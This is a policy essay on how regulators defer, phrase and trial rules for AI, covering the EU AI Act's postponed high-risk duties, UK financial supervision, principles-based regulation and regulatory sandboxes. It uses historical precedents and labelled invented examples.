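The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and meet requirements such as accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It came into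 force six days before the first one. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Unfinished technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. Without a harmonised standard, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as accurate enough and then persuade the authorities. It may also have to redo the work once the standard appears. In the final text, the Council of the EU (2026) and Parliament explain that delays in standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities put the start of the duties at risk and could raise costs significantly.

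Smith reported that the standards bodies were originally to finish by August 2025, a year before the duties began. That left little slack, since a standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission was still pressing for "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. To save time, CEN-CENELEC allowed drafters to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation went well, and to leave the comments for the next version. Some objections will therefore be answered only after firms have started to rely on the text.

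The first standard arrived in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, which covers how a provider organises, documents and controls its work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, companies have been able to use it to show compliance since 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it. It belongs to a set that is also meant to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A firm can follow good procedures and still sell an inaccurate system, so the quality management standard leaves much of the original difficulty unresolved.

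The Commission had first proposed that the duties start after a transition period, which would begin once the standards and other specifications were available. For uses such as credit scoring, the duties would have started by December 2027 at the latest (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The final law has fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fixed dates let firms plan. They also keep the starting date from depending on the standards committees, where, according to the ITU, large technology companies have disproportionate influence. The disadvantage is that if the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce general requirements without them or postpone a second time.

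Much of the burden falls on the people these systems assess, and some of it will outlast the delay. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date stays exempt afterwards unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can keep selling new units. Suppose a firm launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. Only the competitor has to meet the new requirements, and the first firm has a reason to avoid improvements that would count as significant design changes. The postponement added 16 months in which firms can launch exempt systems for uses such as hiring. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, but the law sets no such limit for systems used by private employers and banks.

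The AI Act's existing bans on certain practices remain in force during the delay. The amendment that introduced the delay also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators postponed a broad set of duties while acting at once on one harm they understood well.

The EU will rely largely on trials for evidence. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that reports from the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes must contain lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for changing the law. The amendment also lets more providers test high-risk systems in real conditions and allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox. But countries have until 2 August 2027 to make national sandboxes available, only four months before the first duties begin, and no provider has to join one. Official guidance on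 monitoring systems after sale is due a month after that. Few sandbox findings can therefore affect the rules that start in December 2027, although they may help with later revisions.

### Britain's financial regulators

British financial regulators have written no separate rulebook for AI. *AI in financial services* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that about three quarters of UK financial firms use it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), called for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock that AI caused or worsened. It also called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical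 third parties" by the end of the year, which would put suppliers that many banks depend on under direct oversight.

FIN.'s *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three rejected the description, mainly arguing that existing rules already apply to AI. The fullest published answer is *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. It lists principles from 2023 on how banks should manage the risks of their models, a survey of firms every two years, meetings with risk officers and a forum with industry. The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they might all buy or sell at once and make a crisis worse. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios that would feed into its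 wider testing.

The regulators have a fair point that a bank which uses AI to refuse a loan is still bound by the law. The committee's complaint applies better to how the wait would end. Breeden writes that firms have not yet adopted the more advanced forms of AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that the risks may grow quickly. She promises that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified", but she gives no date and does not say what finding would justify action. A survey every two years could easily miss a rapid change. By April 2026, more than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had designated no critical third parties and was still collecting evidence.

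The criticism had some effect. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the Bank and the FCA agreed to take steps, and that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, credited the Bank with "grasping the nettle to some extent". The FCA had also started a review of AI in retail finance in January.

### The case for restraint

A broader argument for waiting is that new technologies seldom need special rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that existing general law already covers most of the harm. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and people injured by a product can still sue. Judges develop this law case by case, after the facts are known, and it applies equally to everyone.

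Dickinson also doubts that legislators can do better by acting early. They lack the detailed local knowledge that good rules need, and the best-organised companies have the most influence on the rules. Compliance then costs small firms relatively more. His example is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Changing an existing rule is so slow and legally risky that agencies tend to leave it alone.

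His last argument also counts against waiting. If agencies struggle to change old rules, they will also struggle to introduce late ones, as the FDA did with laboratory tests. General law is also weak on AI because victims often cannot trace a harm to one firm's decision. Even the internet, the best-known success of restraint, depended for years on specific duties for telephone carriers.

Waiting also shapes the market, because firms and customers come to depend on products that are legal today. The 1,200 laboratories that the FDA would have had to bring under its rule in 2024 are an example, and the EU's exemption for systems launched before the deadline may create another. Dickinson's worry about protecting incumbents therefore applies to late rules too, since they often exempt the firms that grew up without them.

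Winter and Bullock accept much of the case against early rules but reject the conclusion that governments should do little. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large sums preparing for it, by hiring experts, building secure ways to test models and share information, and creating flexible legal powers. This preparation takes years, and a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late, or may panic and regulate badly. Their argument assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and readers who find that unlikely will think the spending excessive. They also expect the burden on companies to be negligible, though that depends on what information governments demand. But even for less dramatic technologies, postponing a rule is different from postponing the preparation for it.

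### Conditions for a sound deferral

The precedents suggest that before postponing a rule, an oversight body should decide when the wait will end, what would end it sooner, where the evidence will come from, and what the body can do in the meantime.

| Deferral | End date | Trigger for earlier action | Evidence in the meantime | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer services, from 1971 | None | None, but the FCC reopened the question | Public inquiries | Strong over carriers |
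| Laboratory tests, from 1976 | None | None | Scattered cases | Claimed, then denied by a court |
| E-cigarettes, from 2017 | August 2022 | None | Yearly national survey | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Asilomar meeting | Not needed, as the work had stopped | Little until the pause ended | Through research funding |
| EU high-risk duties, from 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 | None | Voluntary trials, mostly late | Bans and other existing law |
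| AI in UK finance | None | None stated | Surveys, meetings and scenarios | Existing rules; no AI supplier designated by April 2026 |

An end date works best if the rule takes effect automatically unless somebody acts to stop it. The EU's duties will start in December 2027 unless legislators pass another amendment, so those who want more delay have to win a vote. With laboratory tests, by contrast, those who wanted a rule had to overcome every obstacle. Legislators can still extend a delay, as Congress did when it renewed its three-year ban on internet access taxes several times and made it permanent in 2016. A body can make renewal harder by promising to publish what it has learned before it asks for more time. It should also limit any exemption for existing products to those on sale when it announces the delay, because otherwise firms have an incentive to launch products before the deadline.

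The trigger should be a number or an event that the body can observe early. Suppose the FDA had announced in 2017 that the old deadline would return if more than 15% of high school students used e-cigarettes. The 2018 survey would have brought the deadline back in November of that year, without a lawsuit and more than a year before the agency moved against flavoured cartridges. Because a trigger can fire by mistake, it is better for it to start a quick formal decision than an automatic ban, unless the harm would be very large or irreversible.

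Evidence has to come from a source that remains available during the deferral. The FDA could have exempted laboratories from approval and still required them to report faulty tests. For the same reason, a body that postpones safety requirements for AI should usually still require incident reports. It also helps if some of the evidence comes from people with no stake in the answer, as it did in the school survey.

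An agency needs a clear legal basis for its power to act and some practice in using it. An agency that has never used a power does not know whether that power would survive a court challenge, and it may lack the staff to apply it quickly. A small early case can test both. Where the harm could spread faster than any agency can respond, the power will not be enough, and a narrow moratorium may be the safer form of delay.

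Suppose a financial regulator is not ready to write rules for AI agents that make payments for customers (the numbers in this example are invented). It announces that a basic set of duties will apply from June 2028 unless it publishes reasons to change them. Until then, firms report each month how many agent payments customers dispute. If disputes exceed 1 in 1,000 agent payments at any large firm, the regulator must decide within 30 days whether to cap the size of agent payments there. It has already checked that it has the power to impose a cap. Customers still bear some risk during the wait, so the regulator also makes firms refund payments that an agent made without authority, which moves part of the cost to the firms because they can do the most to reduce it.

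## Setting provisional principles

An oversight body can set a general duty at once and fill in the details later, instead of postponing the rule. How well this works depends on who checks how firms interpret the duty, and on whether anyone fills in the details.

### One duty at three levels of detail

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place legal requirements on a range from general principles to specific rules. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. A duty to keep frontier AI safe could take any of these forms, which are adapted from their examples:

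1. A developer must make sure that its frontier systems are safe and secure.
2. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer must test it for dangerous capabilities.
3. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer must test it for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol and send the regulator the results.

With the third version, a developer knows exactly what to do and an inspector can quickly check whether it did. But if the developer discovers a danger that the protocol does not cover, it can release the system anyway and still comply. The first version covers that danger even if no legislator anticipated it. However, under the first version, the developer and regulator may disagree about what "safe" means, and the developer may learn only afterwards that it broke the law.

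Firms can also exploit a precise rule. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests. Other precise rules fail even when firms obey them. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) considers a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still infer race from postcodes, and the ban may stop its developer from finding and correcting any resulting bias.

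The right level of detail can differ between duties. Schuett and colleagues would write a specific rule only if people understand the risk well and know which behaviour reduces it. They think regulators can already list the information that developers must report about a model. They would keep duties to prevent misuse general, because the best methods are still changing. Coglianese and Crum suggest another duty that may be ready for a specific rule, which could require a chatbot to respond with crisis line details when someone asks it for instructions on self-harm.

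### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first require frontier developers to follow general principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts should then closely monitor how developers follow them. Before each release, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments should urgently hire people who can judge such evidence. The requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise.

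US nuclear regulation moved the other way. It began with detailed rules but turned towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979. Schuett and colleagues point out, however, that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators know less than the AI industry.

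The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. Most still look sound in late 2026, some more so than others.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Holds: experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are |
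| Many safety practices are new | Partly holds: practices are converging, but there is little evidence that they work |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly holds: they have the models, the data and the money |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds: a firm that delays a release to test more can still lose customers |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Partly holds: the UK's AI Security Institute has expertise, but its access is voluntary |
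| Regulators can judge a firm's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested for AI |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest companies, less clearly for small ones |

Firms may interpret a principle in their own favour, but they may also look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues admit that the gap between private and public interests does not clearly favour principles over rules. Their case for principles depends more on the claim that a regulator can judge a safety plan it could not have written itself. Food inspectors have had to judge such plans since the 1990s.

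### Making the firm write the plan

Management-based regulation requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling risk. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare it with rules that prescribe a technology and rules that set a result. They find that the management-based approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one technology to fit them all and where regulators cannot easily measure the result.

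Meat processing is such an industry. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which did not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests did, but plants sometimes had to ship the meat before the results came back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry plants to write their own hazard plans. An overseer that wants to learn from such a system would take four steps:

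1. The firm writes a plan. It draws a flow chart of production, lists what could go wrong at each stage and identifies the points where it can control the danger. For each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often to check it and what to do if the check fails.
2. The overseer reviews the plan, either before the firm uses it or during an inspection. For fish processors, Canada chose the first option and the United States the second.
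3. The firm records its checks and corrections. The overseer compares these records with what inspectors see in the plant.
4. The overseer compares firms, looking for hazards that one firm missed and others found, and for measures that seem to prevent trouble.

In the last step, the overseer can make a general duty more specific. Suppose twelve AI developers must test "adequately" whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. According to their plans, ten of them let outside experts test the models with safeguards switched off. The overseer asks the other two why they don't. If they have no good reason, and the outside experts have found dangers that the companies' own staff missed, the overseer can make this testing a rule. If the outside experts have found nothing new, the overseer has little reason to require the practice, even though it is common.

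Coglianese and Crum propose this kind of regulation for AI. A firm would document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, test for those failures and give regulators access to the records. Outside auditors could also review the firm's plan. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her. Coglianese and Crum think an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night.

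Studies have found that toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan, and that illness from food fell after hazard plans were introduced. These results are encouraging, but they come from industries where somebody could count the emissions or illnesses, and nobody has a comparable count for many AI harms.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan. Planning costs Cₚ and reveals M, the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm then decides whether to carry it out. The firm expects a penalty of P₁ if it does not plan, and P₂ if it plans but does not follow through.

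Once it has a plan, the firm carries it out if M > −P₂, that is, if doing so costs less than the penalty. Before it knows M, it plans if

E(M) − Cₚ > −P₁,

where E(M) is the gain or loss it expects from the second stage.

In one of their examples, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million, so E(M) is $100,000. If planning costs less than that, the firm will plan without any law requiring it. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a danger to the public, which the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million, E(M) falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm would rather not plan.

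If planning itself costs $50,000, the expected penalty for not planning has to exceed $150,000. A regulator that catches half the firms that fail to plan would need a fine of more than $300,000. AI developers face a similar choice if a thorough test might delay a profitable release. An overseer therefore has to judge how hard a developer looked for dangers, as well as what it did about the ones it reported.

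Requiring firms to plan is sometimes enough to change what they do. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to look for ways of using less, but not to adopt them. About 80% of the plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found, presumably because many of these also saved money. AI safety measures that cost money without saving any are unlikely to spread in this way.

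### Plans that nobody can judge

The early record of the food plans is a warning for Schuett and colleagues' approach. The FDA could inspect each fish processor only once a year. In about half of the visits, according to Coglianese and Lazer, the product line the inspector had come to see was not running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Three years after the system began, most processors' plans still did not comply.

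The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, much as Schuett and colleagues imagine regulators in developers' offices. But the inspectors had learned to examine carcasses, and they generally could not tell whether a plant's plan was any good, only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

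Delays like this can entrench early practice. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms might keep old plans until somebody could review new ones, or change them and operate for years without review. A five-year queue would be much worse in AI, where a developer may replace its leading model several times in that period.

Judging a plan may be easier than writing a rule, but it still takes expert staff. A body with too few experts should probably start with the firms whose mistakes would do the most damage.

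### When firms comply on paper

A firm can have a good plan and complete records without changing what it builds. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns in companies. It reports real progress, from work that often depended on individual enthusiasts before 2022 to the specialist jobs, regular tests and internal review committees described in recent studies.

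However, more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff in several studies feared that it was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise because they had too little time and too few colleagues. In one study from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used selected ones to argue that their model was fair. An inspector reading the file would have seen a long list of tests and might not have known that the practitioners didn't understand them.

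Deng and colleagues call the general problem "symbolic compliance", in which a firm adopts the structures a regulator expects without changing its practices or the risk. They draw on research into American anti-discrimination law, which was vague about what employers had to do. Firms therefore set up procedures and personnel offices, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. A firm's own interpretation of a principle can thus become the accepted standard before anybody has shown that it works.

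One proposal is that regulators ask for fewer standard forms and instead require firms to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. An inspector could ask a firm to name the last release it delayed or changed because of a safety test. If the firm cannot name one, its products may be unusually safe, but more likely the tests have little influence on its release decisions.

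The review is limited as evidence about frontier AI because most of the studies cover older predictive systems and few look at generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside the frontier laboratories. Interviews are the most common method, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the review is better at showing what staff think of their work than how much harm that work prevents. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Still, the studies suggest that companies start hiring and training people when they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. A principle could therefore have some effect early on if firms believe enforcement will follow.

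### The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, insurers and brokers from 2001 to 2013, is the best-known test of principles in supervision. Its rulebook began with eleven principles, including requirements that firms maintain adequate financial resources and treat customers fairly. The FSA also had many detailed rules, but in April 2007 it announced that it would rely more on principles and on the results firms achieved.

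Five months later, savers were queuing outside the branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in north-east England. The bank had grown quickly by borrowing from investors and selling them bundles of its mortgages, and depended much less than other banks on deposits. When investors stopped buying in August 2007, it could not replace the money. News of emergency help from the Bank of England started the run in September, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

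The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2008 that the bank's directors had pursued a reckless business model and that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as a regulator. The committee thought the bank's rapid growth and falling share price should have alerted supervisors.

The FSA's internal auditors reached similar conclusions that March. Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about its weak funding, too few people worked on the case, and senior staff had not checked the quality of the work. Three heads of department had been responsible for the bank in less than three years. After a review in early 2006, the FSA had not given the bank a programme for reducing its risks and had put off the next full review for three years.

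This evidence mainly suggests that there was too little supervision. The FSA could have used its existing principle on adequate resources, since a bank that could not survive a few weeks without new loans plainly lacked them. More detailed rules might not have helped. The rules on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, were very detailed, and Northern Rock looked strong under them. In June 2007 the FSA allowed the bank to calculate its capital needs with its own models, and in July the bank announced a higher dividend.

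The principles were also partly to blame. "Adequate" set no figure that would have alerted supervisors, so the FSA's neglect was easy to overlook. In October 2009 the FSA introduced detailed rules on how much cash, or assets it could quickly sell, a bank must hold to survive a loss of funding. The Turner Review, written by the FSA's chairman and published in March 2009, also criticised the old philosophy of leaving senior managers to judge risk and examining a firm's systems and procedures more than its business model. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it checked whether a developer has a risk committee but not whether the model is dangerous.

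Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that month that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The principles nevertheless passed to the Financial Conduct Authority when it took over in 2013, and it added a twelfth, on good outcomes for consumers, in 2023. Northern Rock had begun to sell bundles of mortgages in 1999, and the regulator learned how dangerous the bank's funding was only when the bank collapsed about eight years later. The new funding rules followed about two years after the run.

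### Informal warnings or binding duties

The FSA's principles were legally binding, but an agency can also announce how it expects firms to behave without making any law. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this practice for industries that are changing fast. He uses "threats" to mean speeches, warning letters and private meetings in which an agency signals that it may act. A formal rule made while the facts are unclear may be wrong and last a long time, and doing nothing leaves the public without a say during a critical period. Wu finds threats much harder to justify in a settled industry.

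One example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to use the applications of their choice. A year later the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. The company settled and paid $15,000.

Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, argues that informal warnings can become a weak default that lasts until a disaster revives interest in regulation. His main case is the FDA's treatment of medical software. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy of not regulating most software whose results a competent person could check before they affected a patient. It revised the draft in 1989, never completed it and withdrew it in 2005. Manufacturers had only this draft to go by for 18 years, while computers spread through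 medicine.

Cortez contrasts this with the FCC, which turned Powell's freedoms into a policy statement in 2005 and into binding rules in 2010. He concludes that threats should be a short step towards binding law. However, the FCC's process took more than six years, and in 2010 a court held that the agency had no authority to enforce the policy statement against the cable company Comcast. Another court struck down most of the binding rules in January 2014. Still, by trying to enforce its policy, the FCC learned that its legal powers were weaker than it had believed. A body that only issues warnings may not discover such a weakness until it urgently needs to act.

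Brito, in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, objects to the method itself because when an agency governs by speech or private letter, the public has no chance to comment and a firm has no clear decision to challenge in court. Madison River paid without admitting wrongdoing, although the FCC had made no rule. Brito also argues that an agency doesn't have to choose between a premature rule and inaction. It can hold an inquiry, run workshops, or start making a rule and stop if the rule proves unnecessary. The FCC didn't open an inquiry into Powell's freedoms until three years after the speech.

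An agency can investigate first, as Brito says, but an inquiry gives firms no guidance while it runs. A binding principle can provide that guidance, and firms can comment on it and contest it if the body consults the public before adopting it. The principle also needs a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the body renews it, so that it does not become outdated like the FDA's draft. The regulator would still have a lot of discretion in applying the principle, but publishing the reasons for each decision would limit that discretion and give other firms more specific guidance.

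### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that describes these duties in detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The duties took effect the following month.

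The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is largely management-based and covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a framework for handling at least four dangers: large cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Before a release, the company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks.

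Under the code, the developer defines the levels of risk and decides which it will accept, although it has to justify the choice. The code therefore does not settle how much risk is acceptable. British MPs put that question first among the gaps in their own country's system. If two companies choose different limits for the same danger, the AI Office will have to decide whether both are good enough. Its decisions could gradually produce a common limit, but other developers can learn from them only if the office publishes them.

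OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. For the first year the AI Office could not fine anyone, so in Coglianese and Lazer's terms the expected penalty for a poor plan was close to zero. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

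The Commission settled some details quickly. In July 2025 it also published a form for summarising training data and guidelines on how much computing power makes a model count as general-purpose. These documents cover things that people can list or measure, but they don't help to decide when a model is safe enough.

The code is provisional by design. Developers can rely on it to show compliance only until a harmonised standard replaces it, and the AI Office is meant to review it at least every two years. These provisions are a better safeguard than the FDA's draft had, but judging by the delays to standards for high-risk systems, the code could be in use for a long time. If it is, regular review will matter more, because companies will have built their procedures around the first version.

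### The UK's five principles

In March 2023 the British government published five principles for AI in every sector:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force of their own. The government asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, using the powers they already had. It chose not to start by placing regulators under a legal duty to take the principles into account, but said it might do so later.

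In spring 2024 several regulators, including the FCA and the communications regulator Ofcom, published plans for applying the principles. More specific guidance has appeared mainly where a strong regulator already existed. For example, under the Bank of England's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, the larger banks should keep a list of their models that supervisors can ask to see, rank the models by risk and have independent staff test them.

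Nobody has a comparable power over frontier developers as such, because the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. A rejected job applicant may have a claim under data protection or equality law, but would first have to find out which regulator is responsible. People in that position most need the principle of contestability, but it is least useful to them.

The British approach is therefore close to what Cortez warned about. The government promised to monitor how well the principles worked, but it set no deadline for them to become law or lapse. It could still set one and, until then, ask each regulator to publish a yearly list of decisions in which the principles made a difference. If a regulator had none to report after two or three years, ministers would know that it needed a binding duty or better supervision.

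## Running a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, an oversight body can watch real customers use a product, whereas a body that sets a general duty learns about the product mostly from what the firm writes. Britain's FCA announced the first sandbox in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). How much a regulator learns from a sandbox depends largely on choices it makes before the first customer uses the product.

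### Designing the trial

Suppose an insurance regulator wants to know whether AI can settle small claims for storm damage. The law requires a licensed adjuster to sign every decision. The regulator could plan a trial in seven steps (the numbers are invented):

1. **State the question.** "Is AI good at settling claims?" is too vague to test. "Does the program pay people who write poor English less than an adjuster would for the same damage?" has an answer. The regulator also writes down what it would do after a yes and after a no.
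2. **Choose the entrants.** It picks three insurers, at least one of them with many customers whose first language is not English. If it took only the most impressive applicants, it would learn little about ordinary firms.
3. **Decide which rules to relax.** It suspends only the requirement for a signature. Insurers must still pay valid claims, obey discrimination law and make good any underpayment.
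4. **Cap the scale.** Each insurer may use the program for at most 2,000 claims, none above £3,000.
5. **Set monitoring and stopping rules.** For every fifth claim, an adjuster estimates the damage without seeing the program's figure. If the program underpays by more than a tenth in over 5% of these checks, the insurer returns to human decisions the same day.
6. **Decide on exit.** The permission ends after 12 months. By then, the regulator must either propose a change to the signature rule or explain why it is keeping it.
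7. **Publish the result.** The report includes tests that failed and firms that dropped out. Otherwise only the three insurers and a few officials learn anything.

Regulators are probably most tempted to skip the stopping rule. A body that has publicized a trial will not want to end it early, and will find reasons to wait for more data unless it has already committed to a numerical threshold for stopping.

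### Free experimentation up to a cap

During a trial, the firm usually learns faster than the regulator, which cannot know in advance what the firm will find out or when. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the policy that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn.

In their model, a firm develops a technology to a level l, which could stand for the number of users or the size of an AI model. The firm cannot return to a lower level. The firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, but only the firm learns more after that. As in their later work on speed limits, the firm wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator wants it to. The regulator can charge the firm an amount φ(l) that depends on the level it reaches.

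The best policy has a simple form:

φ(l) = F if l ≤ L, and φ(l) = ∞ if l > L.

F is a fixed fee for taking part and L is the cap. The firm pays nothing extra for each step up to the cap, but no step beyond it is worth the price, so in practice L is a ban on going further. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that this arrangement resembles a regulatory sandbox.

An invented example shows why the policy works. A regulator and a firm both think there is a 12% chance that a product is harmful. With 1,000 users, the regulator would tolerate a chance of up to 20% and the firm up to 40%, so both would accept the release. With 100,000 users, a failure would do much more damage, so the regulator would tolerate only 5% and the firm 15%, and only the firm would accept the release.

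If the firm finds serious faults and its estimate rises above 40%, it stops even the small trial, as the regulator would want. A tax on each user is unnecessary here and could do harm by making the firm stop when the regulator would want the test to continue.

Suppose the trial runs without incident and the firm's estimate falls to 10%. The firm wants to expand to 100,000 users, but a regulator with the same evidence would refuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". It is especially dangerous when the harm would be rare and extreme, because every month without a disaster makes the firm more confident. They show that a policy without a hard cap, such as a steady tax, can leave the regulator with unlimited losses in the worst case. A cap at 1,000 users prevents the expansion whatever the firm believes.

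The cap leaves some disagreements unresolved. If the firm's estimate is 30%, it will continue with 1,000 users even though the regulator would prefer it to stop. The cap limits the damage in that case, but only monitoring can reveal the problem.

A regulator can raise the cap later, but in the model it should do so only when its own assessment changes, not just because the firm has become more confident. This makes the result most useful to a regulator with expert staff, because one without them has no good reason ever to move the cap. The model also leaves out liability for past harm, so letting a firm experiment freely below the cap does not justify excusing it from compensating people it injures.

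### Britain's financial sandbox

The FCA's sandbox is the oldest and has the best data. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, count 375 applications and 118 accepted firms in the first five rounds, between 2016 and 2019. To get in, a firm had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers and show that it needed the FCA's help. One entrant offered interest-free advances on wages.

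Each firm had a case officer, who helped it design the test and apply for authorisation, the licence that most financial firms need. The firm then tried its product on a limited set of customers for six months, handed in a report and left the sandbox. The FCA did not relax its rules much. It mostly used restricted authorisations, which let a firm do business only on the scale of the test, and it could not waive laws made by Parliament or the EU.

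Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already entered a sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. Firms that get into a sandbox are probably better than average, so comparing them with other start-ups would overstate the scheme's benefits. Over the two years after entry, the earlier firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 each. Their chance of raising any capital was 50% higher.

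The increase was greatest in the first year, for small and young firms, and among investors who were foreign or new to the firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that the FCA's supervision reassured investors who knew little about the firm, and that its advice partly made up for legal expertise the firm lacked. But firms did not enter the sandbox at random dates, and some may have delayed raising money until the FCA accepted them.

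Hellmann and colleagues found weaker evidence of direct benefits. They matched sandbox firms with outsiders of the same age and industry, which gave them 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. The sandbox firms did better than the outsiders but did not improve significantly after entry, so the FCA may have picked stronger firms without making them much stronger. A comparison of 38 pairs could easily miss a 15% increase, so the findings conflict less than they appear to.

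Hellmann and colleagues did find an effect on other firms. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry, and firms in that industry outside the sandbox raised more money. The researchers think competitors copy solutions that the regulator has already accepted. In their example, an equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy shares in small companies, agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the same treatment. However, sandbox firms were concentrated in industries that already had many fast-growing start-ups, so some of the growth might have happened without the sandbox.

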